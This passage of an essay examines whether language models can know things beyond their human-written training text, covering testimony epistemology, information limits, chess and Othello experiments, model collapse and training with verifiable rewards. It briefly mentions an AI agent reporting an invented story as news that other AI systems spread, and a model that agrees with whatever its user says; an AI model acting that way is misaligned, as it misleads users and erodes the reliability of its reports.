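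Silver now wants to do without human text altogether. He left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investors Huang and Lin, describes a "superlearner" that would discover everything from its own experience, from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining. By September the company was worth $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*), but it does not appear to have published any research yet.

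Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, in July 2026 and have published a first result. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* (2026) explains that standard training methods attribute an error to all of a network's weights, so the network partly learns noise. Oak Lab's method assigns credit only to the signals that predict something. If Rosa's agent also received her phone's battery level, it should learn to ignore that signal. In Oak Lab's tests, the method found the real pattern where noise overwhelmed a standard one. This is progress on learning from a noisy stream of data, but it is far from the complete design, which Sutton said in Shanghai nobody can build yet. He thought human-level AI might take another five, ten or twenty years.

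If Silver succeeds, he will have shown that a machine can get its own evidence, but that machine may not be a language model. AlphaZero has learned, in some sense, which chess moves are good, but it can't put this into words, and its success is little evidence about a chatbot's claims. The health agent is a better test for language models because it can start as one, keep talking to Rosa in English, and still learn something from her heart rate that no text contained.

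Experience also can't replace other people as a source of knowledge on every subject. In the essay *The Shape of the Ask*, rustj names other minds as a difficulty for the era of experience. Sutton himself told investors at Sequoia that he couldn't learn what they were thinking from artificial data and would have to deal with them to find out. Silver and Sutton allow for this by counting people as part of an agent's environment, as they are part of a dog's. But then an agent's experience includes what people tell it, so some of its evidence is still testimony. Sutton points out that a teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but not which muscles to move to say "Paris". The child has to learn that by trying, but still relies on the teacher's word that Paris is the capital.

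## The view that dependence on others is no bar to knowledge

Adults hold many beliefs on other people's word. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) listed some of his beliefs for which he had no evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could have looked into any one of them, but not all. He probably lacked the ability to assess the evidence for some, since he had struggled with first-year calculus and doubted he could ever follow the evidence for relativity. If people like Hardwig still know such things, a language model's reliance on human writing doesn't by itself show that the model knows nothing.

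### Knowing without having the evidence

Hardwig argues that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. For example, a patient may know that a cardiologist has trained for years and that other doctors recommend her, but have no evidence of his own about his heart. Hardwig thinks it is still rational for him to believe her diagnosis. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their society discovered more, because each of them would hold more beliefs that they hadn't checked. A patient who insisted on diagnosing himself would also usually get a worse diagnosis.

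Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 collecting data, then measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they were looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a particular number in the paper, and none of them could have done the experiment alone.

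Hardwig reduces such cases to a chain of five people:

- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows that m, and that if m, then o.
- D knows that B knows that n, that C knows that o, and that if n and o, then p.
- E knows that D knows that p.

Nobody in the chain has all the evidence for p. Hardwig concludes that either D and E know p "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the group knows it, and he leaves the choice to the reader.

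If vicarious knowledge is possible, E can know p without having the evidence for it, and a model in E's place should be able to as well. If instead only the group of physicists knows p, a model that has read their paper doesn't know the result, but neither does any human reader. The comparison is weak in one respect, though, because E needs some evidence about D to know that D knows, and a model may have no such evidence about the people whose writing it learned from.

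### Whether trust needs independent reasons

Reductionists think a hearer needs that kind of evidence, while non-reductionists, also called anti-reductionists, allow trust by default. Gelfert (2018) points out in *Testimony* that most philosophers in this debate agree that people get a great deal of knowledge from testimony, and argue only about how.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, C. A. J. Coady objects that almost nobody could supply the evidence that reductionism requires. To confirm that Alice usually tells the truth, a hearer might ask Bill, but would then need Carly to vouch for Bill, and the chain would either return to Alice or go on for ever. Checking the facts in person would avoid this, but nobody has time to check much history, medicine and biology. Some reductionists reply that a hearer only needs evidence about the particular speaker. For example, a hearer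 whose friend often announces new pets can visit and see whether there is a puppy.

A model trained only on text can't go and see the puppy. It can compare sources, however, and this achieves more than one might expect. Suppose a question has ten equally likely answers, and each of two writers is right 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong answers at random. If they work independently, the probability that both are right is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The probability that both give the same wrong answer is 0.6 × 0.6 ÷ 9 = 0.04. When they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore

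0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 80%

although each of them is usually wrong. A model that learned to give weight to this kind of agreement would be doing more than taking each writer's word.

But if the second writer copied the first, the figure falls back to 40%. If both were guessing, it would be 10%. Over many questions, two guessers would agree about 10% of the time and the writers in the example 20%, so a model could detect that the writers weren't just guessing. It would be much harder to tell from the text alone whether they agreed because they had looked at the facts or because they had read the same mistaken book.

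AI-written text could make this harder still. The Google paper *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI agents could produce material that appears to come from many independent sources. In one of its scenarios, an agent finds a fictional social media story about a company's coming collapse and reports it as news, and other AI systems then spread the report. Anyone who counted the reports would find many that agreed, even though they all came from the same invented story.

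The non-reductionist standard is easier for a model to meet, because it requires only that the hearer have no undefeated reason for doubt. But Jennifer Lackey has shown that trust can be too automatic to produce knowledge. In her example, Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes everything Kevin says. When Kevin truthfully tells him that he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn doesn't come to know it, because he would have believed it whatever the evidence against it. A model has the same problem if it agrees with whatever its user says, but not if it gives up a mistake when a user corrects it and still rejects the claim that Lyon is the capital of France.

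Lackey also thinks that default trust is too generous. She imagines someone finding a notebook that aliens have dropped, apparently written in English. In it, the aliens report that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but no reason to believe it either. Lackey's compromise requires that the hearer have at least some reason for trust and that the speaker actually be reliable.

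A model has more evidence than the person who finds the notebook, because its training text includes reviews, retractions and court judgments. It could learn from these what kinds of writing people later had to correct, which might satisfy Lackey's compromise. A strict reductionist would object that the corrections are testimony too, but if Coady is right, most people also fail the strict standard.

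### The teacher who does not believe what she teaches

Lackey's most useful case for thinking about models is a creationist teacher called Stella, who has read the textbooks on evolution but doesn't believe them. In a biology lesson, she tells her fourth-grade pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. Lackey argues that Stella doesn't know this, because knowing something requires believing it, but that her pupils now do. If Lackey is right, a speaker can give other people knowledge that the speaker lacks.

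People could therefore gain knowledge from a model that believed nothing, just as pupils learn about evolution from Stella, who doesn't believe what she teaches. So the fact that millions of people learn from chatbots doesn't show that chatbots know anything.

One could object that the pupils really learn from the textbook writers, who did know, and that Stella only delivers the message. That objection doesn't apply to another of Lackey's cases, in which the speaker isn't passing on what someone else knew. An eye doctor mistakenly tells Persia that her eye drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. She ignores him, sees a badger in the car park and later mentions it to her friend Fred, who doesn't know about the drops. Persia had good reason to distrust her eyes, so her belief isn't justified. But her eyes were working perfectly, and Fred seems to learn from her that there was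 a badger. He needed a reliable report, which a speaker without knowledge can sometimes give.

These cases support the view that a model's users can gain knowledge from it, but they don't settle whether the model itself can have knowledge. Stella had excellent evidence available and lacked only the belief, whereas philosophers dispute both whether a model has such evidence and whether it can believe anything.

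### Human and machine testimony

Some philosophers deny that a machine can testify at all. Fricker (2023), in *Real and Fake Testimony*, treats one person telling another something face to face as the standard case of testimony. Letters, broadcasts and anonymous web pages differ from this case but still come from people. She calls Siri's answers, a phone's spoken directions and ChatGPT's output "fake testimony". Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's outputs can justify a belief only if at least one person accepts responsibility for them.

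A similar theory about human speech holds that when a friend tells you the ice cream shop is open, the friend's assurance helps to justify your belief. Lackey replies that an eavesdropper, Evelyn, seems to learn that the shop is open just as well as you do, though the friend has assured her of nothing. If so, a chatbot's user might also learn without anybody's assurance. Sparrow et al. could answer that the friend is still responsible to you, and that Evelyn benefits from the care this makes the friend take. But then responsibility matters because it makes reports more reliable, and users could also get evidence of a chatbot's reliability by testing it.

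People already treat much of what chatbots write as testimony. According to *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), when a chatbot states that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, people may check the date, look for confirmation or adjust their trust to the subject, as they would with a human speaker. They don't do this when it reports finding something interesting, because they assume it has no such states to report. This describes people's habits well, but people also adjust their trust in thermometers, so the habits don't settle whether a chatbot is a speaker or an instrument.

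Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, call chatbots "surrogate experts", which cannot testify but can direct people to what real experts have written. Alvin Goldman had proposed ways for a novice to judge a human expert, such as checking the expert's track record, possible biases and standing among other experts. Heersmink and colleagues find these hard to apply to chatbots, because developers say little about the training data and even specialists can't explain why a model gives a particular answer. In March 2023, ChatGPT told one of them that Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa in 1815. A reader who didn't know that Leonardo died in 1519 could not have spotted the mistake from the answer.

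Track records are in one respect easier to obtain for models than for human experts, because researchers can ask a model thousands of questions, and few experts would answer that many. The results are less informative about questions unlike those in the test.

Marchal and colleagues start from Hardwig's point that nobody can master every subject, and ask what would justify people in depending on AI agents too. They define an "epistemic AI agent" as one that can pursue goals such as acquiring information without sustained human input, and can change the information environment around it. They deliberately leave open whether it has justified beliefs. To deserve trust, it would need to demonstrate competence, be honest about the limits of its knowledge, and make its claims open to refutation. The last requirement is especially demanding because the agent would have to list its evidence, show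 how it weighed conflicting sources, and state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. Marchal and colleagues admit that this would require better ways of seeing how a model reached its answer.

They also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural material that people have vetted. Models and readers could check claims against these collections, but the system would permanently rely on people.

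### Models as cultural technologies

People can depend on a model without thinking of it as a knower, just as they depend on libraries. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which help people use information that others have gathered. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through the technology, with thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from one mind to another.

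If models are like markets, they can do more than copy. The price of wheat depends on harvests, transport costs and demand that no single trader knows about, but nobody thinks the price knows anything. Similarly, a model might combine what thousands of people wrote into a pattern that none of them had noticed, and still not know anything.

Farrell and colleagues argue that these technologies would have nothing to work with if people didn't perceive a changing world, act on it, and revise their ideas as evidence came in. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't do the same, though in March 2025 they judged all existing systems to be very far from doing so. Their objection to systems that only reorganise what people have found would not apply to one that made and tested its own observations, even if it had first learned a great deal from books.

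### Partial and total dependence

The difference between finding things out and passing them on also limits what follows from Hardwig's argument. Each person depends on others for most things, but some people made the original observations, whereas a model trained only on text depends on others for everything. Hardwig insists that a sound chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence.

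Hardwig requires each chain of reliance on others to end with someone who investigated the claim, but he doesn't require everyone to investigate something. A text-trained model doesn't break this rule. The chain behind "smoking causes lung cancer" leads from the model, through books and articles, to researchers who studied smokers. A world that contained only such models would break the rule, because every chain would lead to another reader. Hila fears a milder version of this among people, who may stop working out the reasons for things once a model reliably gives them the answers.

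Depending entirely on others for a single claim may not be unusual. Hardwig had no more evidence of his own for relativity than a model has. People also depend on language for much of their understanding of abstract ideas. The philosopher Guy Dove has argued that human concepts draw on language as well as on the senses and the body, and that language matters especially for abstract ones. For example, shoppers can see that bread costs more than last year, but they need other people's words to form the concept of inflation from that.

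Across everything a learner believes, however, total dependence on others differs in kind from partial dependence, because even a few independent checks provide evidence about the reports left unchecked. An auditor who opens 50 of a company's 10,000 invoices learns something about the other 9,950, while an auditor who opens none has no such evidence about any of them. Similarly, a person who has checked a few of a friend's reports has evidence about the rest, but a model that can't check any report against the facts has no evidence of this kind.

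But a sample is informative only about similar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of friends who are reliable about their own taste in music but much less reliable about politics. Seeing the new puppy a friend told you about is good evidence that the friend is honest about pets, but almost no evidence that physicists are right about relativity. So a person's advantage over a text-trained model is greatest on everyday matters. On matters remote from everyday life, most people, like the model, can only compare what different sources say.

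*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) assesses grounding by how mistakes get corrected rather than by whether a model depends on people. Over many years, people adjusted thermometers, records and estimates of normal body temperature to fit one another, which made the word "fever" more useful. A model trained on their writing can inherit the benefit of those corrections, which Reynolds calls derivative answerability. It can inherit propaganda just as thoroughly, but propagandists revise their claims to suit an audience or a party. Two models could therefore depend entirely on people, yet one could have much better support for its claims than the other.

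Live answerability, by contrast, requires some way to discover a new mistake and change the answer. If a laboratory instrument measures 3.2 mg of lead in a sample, a recalibration or a second test can expose an error. If a text-only model writes "3.2 mg" because similar reports usually contain such numbers, it cannot check the figure against the sample. A user who points out the mistake makes the model answerable in this sense, though often only for that conversation. Reynolds treats the text-only model as a limiting case, since many current systems can also search for records or run programs.

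## Whether a model can know more than the authors of its training text

If nobody has measured the lead in a sample, and nothing that anyone wrote depends on how much there is, a model trained only on text can't find out. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, turns this into a general limit. It measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss that nobody has seen has one bit of it. The mutual information I(A; B) is the average number of bits by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A. If the world shapes the text, and only the text shapes the model, then

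I(world; model) ≤ I(world; text)

This is the data processing inequality. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that it holds for any way of processing the text, whether random or deterministic. It therefore applies to every training method.

"Text" here means the whole collection, though, which can contain information that no single author had. Suppose one person writes in a letter that a couple's two children are the same sex, and someone else writes in another letter that the elder is a girl. If boys and girls are equally likely, neither letter alone gives any information about the younger child's sex, but together they imply that the younger child is a girl. A model trained on both letters could work this out even if neither writer knew it.

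Text can be informative even when it is inaccurate. If a guidebook writer always confused left and right, a reader who noticed the mistake by comparing another guidebook could recover the correct directions. A historian who works only from documents is likewise limited to the information they contain, but historians often establish things that no chronicler knew. A model with a second source, such as a thermometer or a rater who looks up the facts, is limited to the information in the text and that source combined.

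### Consequences that nobody has drawn

Reasoning can give people new knowledge even when, by the same mathematics, it adds no Shannon information. A theorem follows from its axioms, so it rules out nothing that the axioms don't already rule out. But the proof that there is no largest prime number gave people knowledge they couldn't get just by reading the axioms.

Finzi and colleagues attribute this puzzle to the assumption that the reader has unlimited computing power. To such a reader, the product of two 300-digit primes would be as informative as the primes themselves. A real computer can multiply the primes in an instant, but might need longer than a human lifetime to recover them from the product. The result of a long computation can therefore be new to a reader with limited time, even though the starting point determined it.

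They propose a measure for such readers called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Among all the programs P that can predict some data X within a time limit, take the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

The first term, the length of the program, is the epiplexity. It measures the structure that a reader with this much time can extract. The second term, the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help, measures what still looks random to that reader.

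To test the idea, the researchers used rows of 64 cells, each on or off. At every step, a simple rule set each cell's new state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran each rule for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models quickly learned all there was to learn from a rule that produced a repeating pattern, but made no progress when the rule produced apparent chaos. A third rule produced partly orderly patterns, and the models kept improving as training went on because there was a great deal of structure to find. In all three cases, the first row and the rule completely determine the last row, so a reader with unlimited computing power would have learned nothing from seeing the last row.

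A model can acquire a skill that the writer of its training text never used. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, in which a model has to predict the murderer's name near the end of a detective novel. The novelist may have chosen the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards, but the model has to reason from the clues to the murderer. In a similar experiment, a program produced strings of eight symbols from a table of probabilities, and the models saw only part of the table. They learned to estimate the missing part from the symbols so far. The program never had to do that, because it had the whole table.

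This is a good reason to avoid what Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model trained to predict text can only predict text. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, a 2026 paper about physics, relies on the same distinction: transforming data adds no information in the absolute sense, but it can expose structure that a limited observer would otherwise miss.

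Epiplexity doesn't measure truth or warrant. An invented language with an elaborate grammar would have a lot of epiplexity, and Finzi and colleagues say that the measure doesn't show whether the structure is relevant to any particular task. A theorem is knowledge because it has a proof. A new conclusion that a model draws from people's observations is supported only if those observations are. If the geology model of 1900 had worked out that the continents move, it would have known something that no geologist knew, but its evidence would still have come from other people's observations.

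### Majority votes and a chess experiment

A model can also do better than its sources by averaging out their mistakes. Suppose three people independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

If three people are each right 70% of the time but two of them copy the third, the majority is also right only 70% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when each person is wrong more often than right. If three people answer independently and each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

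In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model gets this benefit from ordinary pretraining. They trained small language models on chess games from the website Lichess, written out as text. For each model, they used only games by players whose rating, a number that rises with wins, was below a ceiling of 1000, 1300 or 1500. They did not give the models a board, the rules or the ratings.

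How well the models played depended on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, a model plays each move with the probability it has learned, so if the players in its data blundered 30% of the time in some position, it will too. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a perfect imitator at this setting can't outperform the best player it learned from. Near temperature 0, the model always plays the move with the highest probability, which amounts to a majority vote. If the blunders were all different moves, the vote removes them.

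At a temperature of 0.001, the models with rating ceilings of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500 in games against the chess program Stockfish. A player rated 500 points above an opponent normally scores more than 90% of the available points. The lower temperature raised the chance of winning from a position by only about two percentage points on average, and most of the gain came from a small number of positions where an ordinary player might make a decisive mistake.

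The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because these players chose more similar moves in common positions than weaker players did, so fewer of their mistakes cancelled out. A vote would not correct a mistake that every player made.

Zhang and colleagues say their result is evidence of removing errors, not of finding solutions that a human expert couldn't devise. The model played better than any of the players it learned from, but its good moves were mostly ones that many of those players would have made. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this "skill denoising" and add two other ways for a model to surpass its sources, "skill selection" and "skill generalization". They studied all three with simulated experts who each knew about different things, and again found that varied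 data helped.

### What Othello-GPT learned from lists of moves

Knowing more than the authors wrote might also mean representing something they left out. The best-known test uses the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of the opponent's discs trapped between their own. Because discs can flip many times, figuring out the current board from a list of moves takes some work.

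Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal Othello moves, without giving it the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. To rule out memorising, they trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its predictions were illegal 0.02% of the time.

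They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the board from Othello-GPT's internal activations, the numbers it computes while making a prediction. At best, the probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained Othello-GPT. Finally, they altered the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. Othello-GPT's predictions then shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. This is better evidence than the probe alone, because it shows that the model was using the information.

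One objection was that a flexible probe might have computed the board state itself. Simpler probes, which can only add up weighted activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Neel Nanda and colleagues solved this problem in 2023. A simple probe worked well when they trained it to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

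Someone who remembers only who placed each disc, and ignores the flips, can also guess much of the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the simple probe with a board on which no disc ever flips. The probe was about 99% accurate, which closed 92% of the gap between that board's accuracy and a perfect score. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, used a different method and reported accuracy of up to 99% in seven other language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5.

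Othello-GPT learned to represent the board, which its training text implied but never stated. This doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality, because the moves determine the board. The AI researcher Andrew Ng took the Othello work to show that language models build world models, and connected this with a qualified kind of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the model acquired a representation of the board and used it, but limits any claim of understanding to Othello.

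### Predicting orbits without finding the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later found the law behind the orbits and could apply it to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts orbits also learns that law and can apply it elsewhere. They trained a network of the kind used in language models on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

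They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The formulas that best fitted the model's answers were nonsense, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and were different for each of the five samples of solar systems they tried. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

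The same researchers tested whether models trained on Othello moves would use the board when learning a new task. One score measured how consistently a model treated two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and another measured how well it told different boards apart. A transformer, the type of network in Othello-GPT, scored 0.70 on the first measure with training on Othello moves and 0.71 without it. On the second, it scored 0.62 with training and 0.84 without. Four other types of network did better on the first measure with training but worse on the second.

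These results are consistent with the probe results, because a network can contain information about the board without relying on it for a new task. Vafa and colleagues found that their models tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When they trained a model to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the right set of legal moves. The original training rewarded only knowing which moves are legal.

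The data processing inequality limits how much a model can learn from its data, and the orbit model shows how far short of that limit a model can fall. The orbits contained enough information to find the law of gravity, since Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that found it with Newton's laws of motion built in. Their own model was small and learned only from coordinates, so it is weak evidence about a chatbot trained on thousands of textbooks that state Newton's law. It is better evidence about laws that nobody has written down, and it suggests that a model could predict the data very well without discovering them.

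### What text leaves out about the senses

People seldom write down what every reader already knows from having a body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, looked for the resulting gaps by comparing models' ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from thousands of people. Some ratings were fairly abstract, such as how exciting a flower is or how easy it is to imagine. Others concerned how much people experience a flower through smell, touch, or actions of the hands, mouth or feet.

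The researchers counted a model as human-like on a question unless they found evidence that it agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The four models together met this standard in 16 of 28 comparisons on the abstract questions, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on bodily actions. GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the senses and actions. On touch, it agreed with individual people more closely than they agreed with one another, although it has no sense of touch.

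GPT-4 was trained on pictures as well as text. Its advantage over the text-only GPT-3.5 was greatest on the questions most closely related to vision, and the strength of a question's relation to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in that advantage. For Google's Gemini and its text-only predecessor PaLM, the figure was 26%. Pictures probably helped, but the models in each pair also differed in other ways.

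A low score can mean that the information is missing from the text, or that the model has it but doesn't use it when answering. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of words. The correlation between the model's pattern of ratings and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English result to 0.58, and training on ratings of the senses alone also improved the ratings of bodily actions. These gains across languages and types of rating suggest that the model already had some of the information and learned to report it. But training in a question-and-answer format helped much less.

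Newer models show a similar contrast. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4, to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract words such as "justice". For each word, they compared how often the models' and people's answers involved the senses, feelings, social life or word associations. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models were not reliably better. But when the models were asked to rate words directly on such qualities, the best one came within about 0.1 of the human figure, and larger models did better.

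None of these studies could have found a model that knew more than people, because they used people's ratings as the standard. They show which subjects people's writing covers poorly, and on those subjects a model is unlikely to know more than the people who wrote its training text unless it has another source of information.

### Training a model on its own text

If a model can work out things that the people who wrote its training text did not, it might write them down and learn from them. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) and *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) both apply the data processing inequality to this idea. If the next version of a model learns only from text the current version generated, it can't have more information about the world than the current version. But a model with limited computing power might still benefit, just as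 a person can learn something by thinking over what they already know.

One possible benefit is consistency, which majority voting can destroy. Suppose three writers put three churches, A, B and C, in order of age, oldest first:

- The first writer's order is A, B, C.
- The second writer's order is B, C, A.
- The third writer's order is C, A, B.

Two of the three writers put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A. A model that followed the majority on each pair would contradict itself, although none of them did.

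Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, suspected that this was one reason language models contradict themselves. They trained small models from scratch in an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, which work like "comes before" and "comes after". The models learned from consistent texts but still ended up with inconsistent beliefs. Each model then trained on texts it had generated to express its current beliefs, and its beliefs gradually became more consistent. When the researchers introduced a new fact, the models also adjusted related beliefs roughly as the rules of probability require. Models that had stopped training on their own texts did not keep their beliefs consistent in this way.

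An internalist would probably count this as an improvement, since a person who notices and resolves a contradiction has better reasons for their remaining beliefs. But resolving a contradiction doesn't always make those beliefs more likely to be true. The three claims about the churches can't all be true, but a model may resolve the conflict by giving up a true one.

Repeated self-training can also fail badly. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* describes a model that judged other outputs and then trained on its own judgements. It became stricter each round until it rejected nearly everything, although each round's criticisms looked reasonable on their own.

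The best-known failure is model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. According to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), models that train on the output of earlier models gradually lose the variety of the original data. Rare information is especially likely to disappear. If one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain village, and a model generates 1,000 sentences to train its successor, the probability that none of them mentions the village is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a successor trained only on those sentences will have no information about the village, and neither will later models trained only on its output.

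Keeping the original data changes this. Suppose a model estimates the average height of adults from 100 measurements whose standard deviation is 7 cm. Its typical error is 7/√100 = 0.7 cm. It then generates 100 new heights around its estimate, a second model learns only from those, and so on. Each generation adds as much random error as the first, so the variance after k generations is

k × 0.7²

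After 100 generations the typical error is 7 cm. If each model instead learns from the original measurements together with everything generated since, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, and the variance is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) × 0.7²

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the typical error stays below 0.9 cm however many generations follow. The estimate is still slightly less accurate than one based on the original measurements alone. Real language models are far more complicated, but the same reasoning applies to the village, because a successor whose training data still includes the original sentences can learn about it again.

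By 2026, researchers treated collapse as one hazard among several. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from models' poor judgment of their own work and concludes that both limit self-improvement. Finzi and colleagues, however, cite several studies in which generated text made models more capable. The outcome depends largely on whether anything outside the loop can correct the model. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which is sceptical about self-improvement, argues that it depends on whether the system can still be proved wrong, not on whether people remain involved. New measurements can prove it wrong, and so can a fixed verifier such as a proof checker. A proof checker's verdicts add no Shannon information to the axioms, which already determine them, but a model that could not have predicted the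 verdicts can still learn from them.

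## Whether proofs and other automatic checks give grounds that do not come from people

The rules of chess determine whether a position is checkmate, regardless of anyone's opinion. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned only from results decided by rules in this way. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it began by playing at random, with no knowledge of the games except their rules. Within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

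AlphaZero's neural network gave each possible move a probability and estimated who would win from the current position. A search used these numbers to decide which continuations to explore. The program played against itself, and the results of the games trained the network, which made the next search better. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists the champion programs AlphaZero beat as Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi, and AlphaGo Zero, which had also learned Go without human games. Stockfish and Elmo relied on rules of thumb that people had written for each game.

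People invented chess, so AlphaZero depended on them for its standard, but they didn't decide which moves win. If every grandmaster had thought a certain sacrifice was a blunder, and AlphaZero kept winning with it, the wins would have been evidence that the grandmasters were wrong. What AlphaZero learned was narrow, however, since a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

### Training with verifiable rewards

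Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies the same idea to language models. In a common version, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, perhaps eight, and the verifier gives each one a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training algorithm then compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

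If two of the eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. A positive advantage makes a solution's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If all eight solutions fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

How much the reward depends on people varies with the verifier. For a competition problem, the verifier usually compares the model's final answer with an answer key that somebody had to work out, and a misprint in the key would reward a wrong answer. Software tests depend less on people because they run the model's program and check the results, though people usually choose what to test. A proof checker, such as Lean or Isabelle, accepts a proof the model has written in a formal language only if every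 step follows by a fixed rule from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. It would reject a faulty proof even if every mathematician believed the conclusion.

### A model that sets its own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the model choose its own training problems. Each problem involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program that sorts a list and drops the smallest number turns 3, 1, 2 into 2, 3. The model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write the program from examples. Another program then runs the code in Python to check the model's answer.

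The same model proposes the tasks and solves them. If it solves a proposed task in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for proposing it is

1 − s, or zero if s is 0 or 1

A task the model solves in one of eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, one it solves in six of eight earns 0.25, and one it always or never solves earns nothing. This encourages the model to set itself problems that are hard but solvable.

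Zhao and colleagues began with a small model already specialised in code and supplied a single example task, a program that returns its input unchanged. After the model trained only on programs, its average score on mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1. Its overall score of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected.

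The "zero" refers only to this later training. The model had already learned mathematics and programming from human writing, and people had designed Python and the three types of task. Larger models gained more. One with 3 billion weights gained 5.7 points, and one with 14 billion gained 13.2. The method seems to depend heavily on what a model already knows, so it may only draw out abilities the model learned in pretraining.

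### Whether the training adds ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this is what training with verifiable rewards does. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem each time, its chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts is

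1 − 0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 92%

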